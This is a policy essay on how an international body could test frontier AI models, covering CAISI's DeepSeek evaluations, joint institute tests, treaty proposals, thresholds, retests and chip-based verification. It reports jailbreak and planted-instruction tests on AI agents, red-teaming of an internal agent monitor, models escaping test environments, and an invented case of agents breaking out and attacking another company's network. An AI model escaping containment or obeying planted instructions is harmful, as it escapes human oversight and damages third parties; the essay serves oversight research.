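Suppose other states will rely on the tests only if the tests have at least a 70 per cent chance of finding a dangerous ability, and the host state will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak. No option in the table meets both conditions. But testing on the premises would meet both if better security cut its risk of a serious leak from 2 to 0.8 per cent. So research on secure testing could make an agreement possible even if neither side relaxed its requirements.

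The risk also grows with the number of testers. If ten national institutes each held a copy of the weights, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

One international body testing for everyone could be safer than ten institutes testing separately, if governments trusted it enough to give up their own access to the models. They probably would not, because a state with its own national tester would tend to see the international one as an additional risk.

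The official said in September that American systems should be secure before partners received the models, which suggests a worry about what a foreign government could do with a working model even if it never copied the weights. AISI's December tests show why that is a serious concern. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled, took over the simulated network at a median cost of $168 a run. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake made the attack easier, so a real target could be much harder. Still, anyone with that kind of access could look for weaknesses in other countries' networks before the owners could use the same model to fix them.

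The tester's connections matter for the same reason. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the security of the simulated network, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency. This gives AISI expertise that few other testers have, but a suspicious government would see it as a direct route from the test laboratory to an intelligence service. The White House was wary of giving one of its closest allies early access, and China would presumably be much more wary of a body employing American and British staff.

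A data-only body avoids some of this, because a chip inventory cannot break into a network, even if it could help a saboteur.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In June 2025, the Commerce Department told CAISI to evaluate both American and "adversary" AI systems for security weaknesses and malign foreign influence. It also told CAISI to promote American leadership in international AI standards and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, so CAISI was meant to help American companies while examining their foreign competitors.

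CAISI published its first big report on a Chinese developer on 30 September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI could run the DeepSeek models on its own servers without the company's help because DeepSeek had published the weights.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more. CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. It found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average to reach similar performance on 13 of the benchmarks.

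The models differed more in the security tests. CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's training to refuse. With it, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American comparison models complied with 8 per cent. In another test, CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would come across during a task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as those built on the American frontier models.

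The comparison is open to question because a company that serves a closed model from its own computers can add filters, while somebody who downloads a model gets only the model. This can make the downloaded model look worse trained than it is. The result is still relevant to people who download DeepSeek, since they go without those filters. CAISI also tested gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, which partly answers the objection. A fully fair design would have reported separate comparisons for open models and for hosted services.

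CAISI also tested how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The count may be accurate, but CAISI examined only one country's official claims. An evaluator with no stake in the rivalry might also have tested for misleading claims favoured by the US government. DeepSeek might still have done worse, but readers would have had more reason to believe the result.

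The report's presentation made it look even more like an accusation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. The first claim goes somewhat beyond what benchmark scores can show, and the second is a policy judgement. Presenting these claims alongside the test results gave critics an easy reason to dismiss the results as well.

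The evaluator's nationality seems to have mattered less for the scores than for which questions CAISI asked and how the government used the answers. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the main tests. The broad result on ability also has some support from outside the United States. Britain's AISI found in July 2026 that a newer DeepSeek model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated network attack. That finding is not neutral confirmation, because Britain is an American ally, and it concerns a different model.

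An international body could reduce this problem by setting its questions before choosing the models, and by using the same questions for every country's models. It would also have to prevent ministers from announcing its results. Equal treatment is difficult for CAISI because it needs the goodwill of American developers to see their unreleased models but needs nothing from DeepSeek.

### Do different testers get the same answer?

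National institutes have tried testing models together. The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. China has a similar institute but is not a member.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its general academic knowledge, its performance in different languages, and how often it made things up when answering questions about a document it was given. The exercise was mainly a trial of methods. It showed that seemingly minor choices in how a test is set up can change the score, so two honest institutes may score the same model differently.

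A second exercise, led by Singapore, covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, gave them to two models, and compared how an AI judge and human reviewers scored the answers. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The AI judge and the humans disagreed often enough that the institutes advised keeping people involved in the scoring. An international body would have an advantage in this kind of testing because it could recruit native speakers that an institute in London or Washington may lack.

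In 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents. One set of tests covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another covered cyberattacks. Settings such as the number of attempts and the randomness of the model's answers affected the results. The testers also had to read the records of what the agents did, since an agent may fail a task only because one of its tools is broken.

Some disagreement would remain even if every institute used an identical setup. Suppose two institutes each give a model ten attempts at a task, and its true success rate is 30 per cent. They would report the same number of successes only about 19 per cent of the time. About 22 per cent of the time, their results would differ by at least three successes, such as 2 and 5. A government that wanted to reject the less favourable result could present the difference as evidence of incompetence or bias. Testers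 can reduce this risk by giving the model more attempts and agreeing in advance how large a difference they will attribute to chance.

The joint tests show that institutes from different countries can work together and improve one another's methods, but not that they would agree in a politically difficult case. Their governments were mostly friendly, the first model was already public, and no treaty depended on the results. Cooperation would be much harder if there were a disputed finding about an unreleased Chinese or American military model.

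### What a treaty body could learn from them

AISI shows that a government tester outside the AI companies can become technically good within three years and produce results that developers take seriously. A treaty body could copy much of this. It could start with Inspect, hire former AISI staff, and test open-weight models on its first day without waiting for consent. It could also publish a list of frontier models that it had not tested. If AISI had published such a list, the public could have learned from it, rather than from the Financial Times, that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 before release.

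Other parts of AISI's success depend on Britain's position. AISI has informal relations with developers and British public funding, and the British government could lobby Washington when access stopped. An international secretariat would have no such alliance with the United States. It would need states to promise access in the treaty, with a deadline for granting it. If only developers made that promise, their governments could still overrule them.

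The EU's approach would also be hard for a treaty body to copy, because companies comply largely to keep selling to Europeans, and a treaty body doesn't control access to a market. Its member states could create the same incentive by banning the sale of untested models. If enough countries with large markets joined, this might work with commercial developers, though not with military projects. American security agencies could still insist on testing models first.

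CAISI stayed open, but it spent much of 2026 with a small budget and no permanent director, while its safety reports stopped appearing. The large powers could weaken an international body in the same way, by delaying appointments or cutting its budget, without withdrawing from the treaty. Multi-year funding and a fixed term for the director would make that harder. A duty to publish at least a short account of every test would also help, although the states with the most advanced models would probably resist it as a threat to their secrets.

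## Which designs would let a body test models without making it the judge?

If states turn against an inspectorate mainly when it judges them, one remedy is to have different people test and judge. Existing proposals for an AI body separate the two to very different degrees. To compare them, it helps to ask who tests the models, who sees the results, who judges whether somebody has broken a rule or crossed a threshold, and who acts.

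### Bodies that test models themselves

Article XIII of a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would let an international agency require tests of any model whose declared training stayed within the treaty's limits. The agency's own officials would run the tests, either at its facilities or at chip clusters it monitors. The agency would also choose the methods and could change them.

The article is much more restrictive about sharing the results. The agency may tell member states which tests it ran and give them a summary, but it doesn't have to do either. No state gets access to a model it did not train unless the model's owner agrees. The director-general can release details to states or the public if he or she thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

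Under Article XIII, the tests are meant to show whether the treaty's thresholds need revising. A developer that kept to the training limits has therefore done nothing wrong if its model turns out to be dangerous. The result suggests that the limits are too loose and should be tightened for everybody. This is a clever way to keep the testers from judging individual developers, but the agency still has a great deal of discretion, and member states would see little of how it was used.

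*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a slower, five-stage route to an international agency. National AI institutes first test frontier models, then share data and research through their international network. Next, governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits. Compliance monitoring starts only in the fourth stage, and consists of comparing what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings. The fifth stage is a trial of data-centre audits, to check that nobody has tampered with monitoring features on the chips. Belfield thinks states could eventually let the agency's auditors run tests at data centres as well.

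National regulators would decide whether a company could release a risky model. The agency would certify each state's system of regulation, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. That penalty would put little pressure on the United States, which already uses export controls to decide who gets such chips. A gradual start has a precedent in the IAEA, whose first safeguards, Belfield notes, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

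Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, would start with a small UN unit that tests models with developers' consent. He would build it from what the UN already owns, such as its International Computing Center, and invite developers to extend to it the voluntary agreements they have with AISI and CAISI. He asks why the other 191 countries should not get the assurance that two already have. But he does not say who would see the results or what would follow from them, and the unit could lose access overnight, as AISI did. Accascina admits that neither the United States nor China seems keen to open its labs to a multilateral body, but he argues that a nuclear inspectorate looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work.

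### Bodies that check regulators or records

An international body could also leave model testing to national authorities and examine those authorities. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed such a body, the International AI Organisation, modelled on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. As Belfield describes it, the organisation would monitor and certify jurisdictions, while the agency he proposes would monitor companies and computing clusters. He regards the difference as a matter of degree.

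A certifier would ask, for example, whether a country's regulator can demand models for testing, has enough competent staff and tests every large model. It would never have to call a particular model dangerous. It would still make a weighty judgement, because withdrawing a certificate condemns a whole country's oversight. Belfield also points out that the aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies are not supported by a non-proliferation regime, whereas the IAEA is supported by the NPT.

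*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving national testers much more power. Under the proposed treaty, any developer above a computing threshold would have to accept audits of its models, information security and management. An international network of national institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This would make the network both judge and enforcer, although no single country would control it.

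The technical secretariat that War on the Rocks describes is closer to a data-only body. The United States and China would run it jointly to support an agreement between them to declare large training runs. The secretariat would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, it would request managed access, meaning a visit under conditions that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are.

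The essay is about computing, but the same sequence could work for model tests, with the secretariat requesting a test only when the records looked wrong. The inspected side should also be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The essay concedes that it is still conjecture whether this is technically possible against a hostile state. Even routine reports, taken together, could reveal a laboratory's schedule, perhaps to analysis software that does not exist yet.

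### Bodies that set standards

In October 2026, 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about models that had broken out of test environments. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, they want developers to keep models with hacking skills off outside networks by default. An international body would standardise safer ways to give such models internet access. Developers would have to report containment failures, and the body would keep a record of them, which would eventually become public.

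CNA reported that the signatories also want independent oversight and consider voluntary commitments inadequate. But their three recommendations do not include testers for the international body. The body would have to judge which containment practices are good enough, but it could do so before any particular company was in trouble. Yann LeCun, a researcher who did not sign, attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. If he is right, a containment standard may be a good response to them.

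Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in July 2026. AI companies would fund it, the US government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most seats on its board. TechCentral reported that companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a frontier model from any country would have to pass the tests before its developer could offer it in the US.

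Hassabis wants the body to write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on security-related tests, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. He hopes it will become a starting point for international standards. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

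Once the tests became compulsory, this body would be a judge, because a model that failed could not be sold in the United States. If they stayed voluntary, the body might achieve little. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US telecoms regulator quoted by TechCentral, has said that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". China has called for a global organisation open to all countries, so it would be unlikely to accept an American body's verdicts.

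### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who judges | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Article XIII | The agency's officials | The agency; states may get a summary | The agency interprets the results | Nobody acts against the developer; thresholds may change |
| Belfield's agency | National institutes, perhaps the agency later | Partner governments, probably the public | Regulators judge models; the agency judges regulators | Regulators block releases; exporters withhold chips |
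| Certified jurisdictions (Trager) | National authorities | National authorities | The organisation, but only on a country's oversight | National regulators |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Auditors | The network of institutes | The network | The network, which can pause development |
| Technical secretariat | Nobody by default; it could request access | The two governments | The two governments, by rules agreed in advance | The two governments |
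| Scientists' letter | Not the body | The body gets incident reports, later the public | The body, on what counts as good practice | Not specified |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body and US agencies | The body and US agencies | The body | The United States can keep a model off its market |
| Accascina's UN unit | The unit, with developers' consent | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

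The technical secretariat separates the roles most clearly, but it would serve only two governments, both able to analyse the evidence themselves. If it had a hundred members, many would need someone to tell them what a result meant. Under the draft treaty, the agency would not judge the developer, but knowledge would be concentrated in the agency. Accascina's unit could become almost any kind of body, depending on the terms of its first agreements with developers.

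### Fixing thresholds and methods in advance

Negotiators can limit how much the staff of any testing body decide for themselves. Suppose, for example, that a treaty requires states to meet when a model can complete a simulated attack on a company network in at least half of its attempts. A developer reports that its new model succeeded in 46 of 100 attempts.

At 95 per cent confidence, the true success rate lies between about 37 and 56 per cent. Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on how the treaty handles that uncertainty:

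- If the measured rate has to reach 50 per cent, the model has not crossed it.
- If the whole range has to lie above 50 per cent, the model is not even close.
- If the developer has to show that the whole range lies below 50 per cent, it has failed to do so, and states must meet.

Choosing between these rules means deciding who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe both sides in their review. Righetti assumes that someone will have to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous. He suggests imagining a test that would clearly convince them, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon, and working back to a practical one. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to provide evidence that a model is safe.

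Besides the rule for uncertainty, negotiators would have to agree on the task, the number of attempts, the software around the model, the computing budget and whether the model's safeguards are on. They would also have to agree on how to score cheating, since METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold with that choice. A tester following such a protocol would have little left to decide except whether each attempt followed the rules.

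All this makes a test faster to run, but the agreement takes longer to reach. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set computing thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and capability thresholds would probably be harder to agree on. The agreement would also need frequent revision. For computing thresholds, Miotti and Wasil suggested at least one review meeting a year, while Heim and Koessler thought revisions might be necessary every couple of months.

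If everything about the test were public, developers could train for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to protect their criteria against this kind of gaming. Negotiators could publish the rules and the type of task but keep the exact tasks secret until after the test. The developer would then have to trust whoever wrote the tasks, so the test would again depend a little on the writers' discretion.

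Fixing the rules in advance still requires judgement, but the negotiators make it instead of the tester, before they know whose model it will affect. That is an advantage, though a government with a strong AI industry will have a fair idea of which rules would suit its companies.

### Starting a test

A body that chooses which models to test can be accused of singling someone out. Triggers take away some of that choice. The treaty lists events that lead to a test, and the secretariat checks incoming data against the list. When it finds a match, it sends a request to the developer and the host state. The list might include a break-in by a model, a training run much larger than the developer declared, or a score within a few points of a threshold.

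Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic audits, automatic monitoring, and reviews after new releases and serious incidents. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse once the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. For an international body, this could mean that a test result stops counting when the developer substantially changes the model.

States could also start a test by requesting one. Someone would then have to decide whether the request is reasonable. Requiring a vote, as the CTBTO does before an inspection, can protect a powerful state, but without a vote, rivals could use repeated requests to disrupt one another's developers. Allowing each state only a few requests a year would limit this, but negotiators would have to argue about the number, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about inspections in 1963.

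Triggered tests help with secrecy because they expose fewer models to outsiders than routine tests do. They also start later, because the body waits for something to look wrong, and a dangerous model that has caused no incident may go untested. Part of the judgement moves to the people who write the list of triggers, and part to those who classify incidents. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff saw a warning and thought that the test could continue. If the developer alone decides whether an event is serious enough to report, it also decides whether the body can ask for a test.

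### Choosing the testers

States could send mixed teams of testers nominated by rival countries. Each team would run an agreed protocol, and every member would sign the record of what happened. An American and a Chinese expert who watched the same 100 attempts could still disagree about their importance, but it would be hard for either government to claim that the other had invented the score. If the team had to agree on a report, one member could block it, so it would be better to let members sign the common facts and attach separate interpretations.

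Mixed teams could leak secrets, since a Chinese tester in an American laboratory might learn things that help Chinese developers, and vice versa. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* warns that a verifier from a country with frontier developers might go easy on its own companies or use an inspection to spy on others. It therefore considers countries without frontier models, such as Australia, well placed to help, but doubts that Beijing would regard Australia, an American ally, as neutral.

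Testers from rival countries cancel out each other's bias, but they put the developer's secrets at some risk. Testers from other countries have less use for those secrets but may know less about frontier models. A team could include both, with Australians or Kenyans operating the model and American and Chinese experts checking the records afterwards. Vetting everyone would take time, so the body would need a list of approved people before it planned a test. Governments would still decide how to interpret the score.

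Accreditation would allow the body to use outside testers instead of its own. The body would set requirements, examine applicants, check samples of their work and withdraw approval from those that test badly. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement at national level, with an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor.

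The body could accredit testers in the host state, who might get access to a model quickly and without exposing it to foreigners. Their weak point is independence, because a tester who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. An international fund could pay the testers and assign them instead. The body would still have to judge the testers, though not the models, and removing accreditation from a tester that its government backs could be almost as contentious as criticising a model from that state.

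### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the most advanced arrangement so far. In October 2026 Anthropic said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same system access as its own risk-assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

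Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. But Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and those at the lowest level would need its approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

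Embedded evaluators can work before a model is finished and notice problems that a short test would miss. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider limited to querying a finished model could not have examined that system.

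Independence is again the problem, because the companies choose their evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first evaluator was Accenture, which it pays directly and already ran a joint business group with. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Evaluators can get independent funding. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times CAISI's annual budget.

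Prolonged access also prolongs the security risk. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and had separately probed its public systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. Thieves who want a developer's secrets might still find its evaluators easier to attack than the developer itself.

An international body could place accredited evaluators at every frontier developer and ask them for findings only. The evaluators would still judge what was worth investigating and reporting, and the developers' redactions could affect what everyone else learned. A public list of redactions and refused requests would at least show where information was missing.

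### Results, replies and retests

The body can publish results without a verdict. Its report would give the model's name and version, the software, the number of attempts and the score, but would not say whether anyone had broken a rule. The CTBTO works roughly this way. But if an AI treaty set a threshold of 50 per cent, a score of 57 per cent would amount to a verdict unless the treaty left room for interpretation.

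Publishing a detailed account of a successful attack could also help real attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest shortened or redacted reports for the public and full ones for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. The draft treaty's optional summaries protect more secrets, but other states could not tell whether the agency had interpreted its own results fairly.

A right of reply lets the developer and the host state point out mistakes before a result is published. The body sends them a draft, allows perhaps a week for comments, corrects factual errors, and publishes any remaining objections alongside the result. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have this opportunity without being able to influence the conclusions. A week's delay is tolerable for most findings. For an urgent one, the body could send governments the preliminary score at once and add the reply later.

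Retests need stricter rules. Suppose a model's true success rate is 55 per cent and the threshold is 50. In a test of 100 attempts, the model has about a 13 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold by luck. If the developer can take the test three times and keep the lowest score, the chance of escaping rises to

1 − 0.87³ ≈ 34 per cent.

If the body instead combines all 300 attempts, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The treaty should therefore require testers to combine the results of any retest with the first result, unless they made a mistake that spoiled the first test. Someone would have to decide what counts as a spoiled test, and developers would probably claim that many were. Replies and retests cause some delay and don't remove the need for judgement, but they make testers explain their judgements.

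### Proving which model took the test

A developer could report an accurate score for the wrong model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas on a chip. These could guard against this problem in four steps.

1. The developer and the body approve the test software together.
2. The chip loads the software and the model into the protected area. It calculates a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one of the model's parameters.
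3. The chip runs the test and signs a record of both fingerprints, the number of attempts and the score.
4. A verifier compares the model's fingerprint with that of the model the developer uses or sells.

The body can then trust the score without seeing the parameters, and the developer never sees more of the test than it approved. This protects secrecy very well, but the last step requires some access to the developer's data centre, or a similar signed record from the chips there. The body would also have to count every run, because otherwise a developer could run the test 20 times and submit only the record it liked.

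Frequent updates are a practical difficulty. Each one changes the fingerprint, even if it barely affects the model, so the body would need a rule for when an old result still applies. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of the technology soon, although chip security remains a concern. They also mention a more ambitious idea, an AI system that both sides trust to run the evaluation, but this depends on favourable progress in AI.

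A verified score is only as good as the test behind it. Scher and Thiergart warn that there may still be no effective tests for many important properties even if the security problems are solved. The people who choose and approve the test software would therefore have much of the influence that testers have today.

### One score in three designs

The invented case can show how these arrangements would work together. Suppose the developer reports its 46 successes in 100 attempts on day 0. On day 10, agents running on the same model escape from a test environment and break into another company's network, taking more steps than the treaty's test involves. The developer reports the incident on day 13, within a 72-hour deadline.

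The developer reported the score honestly, but it used the standard test software, while the escaped agents had better tools. With those tools, the model would succeed in 228 of 400 attempts, or 57 per cent. The range for the true rate would be about 52 to 62 per cent, entirely above the threshold. The timings below are also invented.

| | Agency with its own testers | Certified national regulator | Secretariat with triggered tests |
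|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the 46 per cent on day 0 | The agency | The host state's regulator | The secretariat and all member states |
| Who learns of the break-in on day 13 | The agency | The regulator | The secretariat and all member states |
| Who learns of the 57 per cent | The agency, on day 25 | The regulator on day 40, if it orders a retest | The team and the host state on day 30; all members on day 37 |
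| Main dispute | The agency's methods and what it disclosed | Whether the regulator did its job | Whether the trigger applied and which score counts |

The agency has both reports and the right to demand the model, so it finds out first. It gives the model better tools because it wants to know what an attacker could do. It then becomes a party to the dispute however it reports the score of 57 per cent. If it publishes the score, the developer can object that the agency changed the software after seeing a result it didn't like. If it gives other states only a vague summary and the score leaks, they can accuse it of protecting the host state.

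If the agency followed Article XIII closely, the result would lead to a review of the treaty's thresholds instead of a meeting about this model. The developer might have little to fear, but every company planning a training run of similar size would have a reason to dispute the test.

Under certification, only the host state handles the case. Its regulator may conclude that 46 per cent is below the limit and treat the break-in as an ordinary security failure, in which case nobody learns of the 57 per cent. If the international organisation reviews the country 14 months later, the model will be old, and the organisation will have to decide whether one mishandled case makes the whole country's oversight inadequate. Withdrawing the certificate would hurt every developer in the country, so the organisation would probably recommend improvements instead. This design is the worst of the three for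 early warning, though governments may find it the easiest to accept.

The secretariat can't demand access to the model, but its list of triggers for a request includes any break-in by a model within 10 percentage points of the threshold, so it sends one on day 13. The host state might argue that the break-in resulted from a badly built test environment and is weak evidence about the model. If the state refuses access, all members learn of this by day 20 and can draw their own conclusions.

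If the host state agrees, a mixed team tests the model on the developer's premises. The protocol requires tests with both the standard software and the best available tools, and the model scores 47 per cent with the standard software and 57 per cent with the best tools. The developer has a week to reply, so member states receive both scores and the reply on day 37. The agency would have had its answer 12 days earlier, but with this design the states have it too.

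They still have to know which score counts. If the treaty specifies the standard software, states don't have to meet, even though the best available evidence puts the model above 50 per cent. If it specifies the best available tools, states must meet, and the developer can dispute only whether the team followed the protocol. If it specifies neither, governments will argue about the software on day 37, when everyone knows which company and which country stand to lose.
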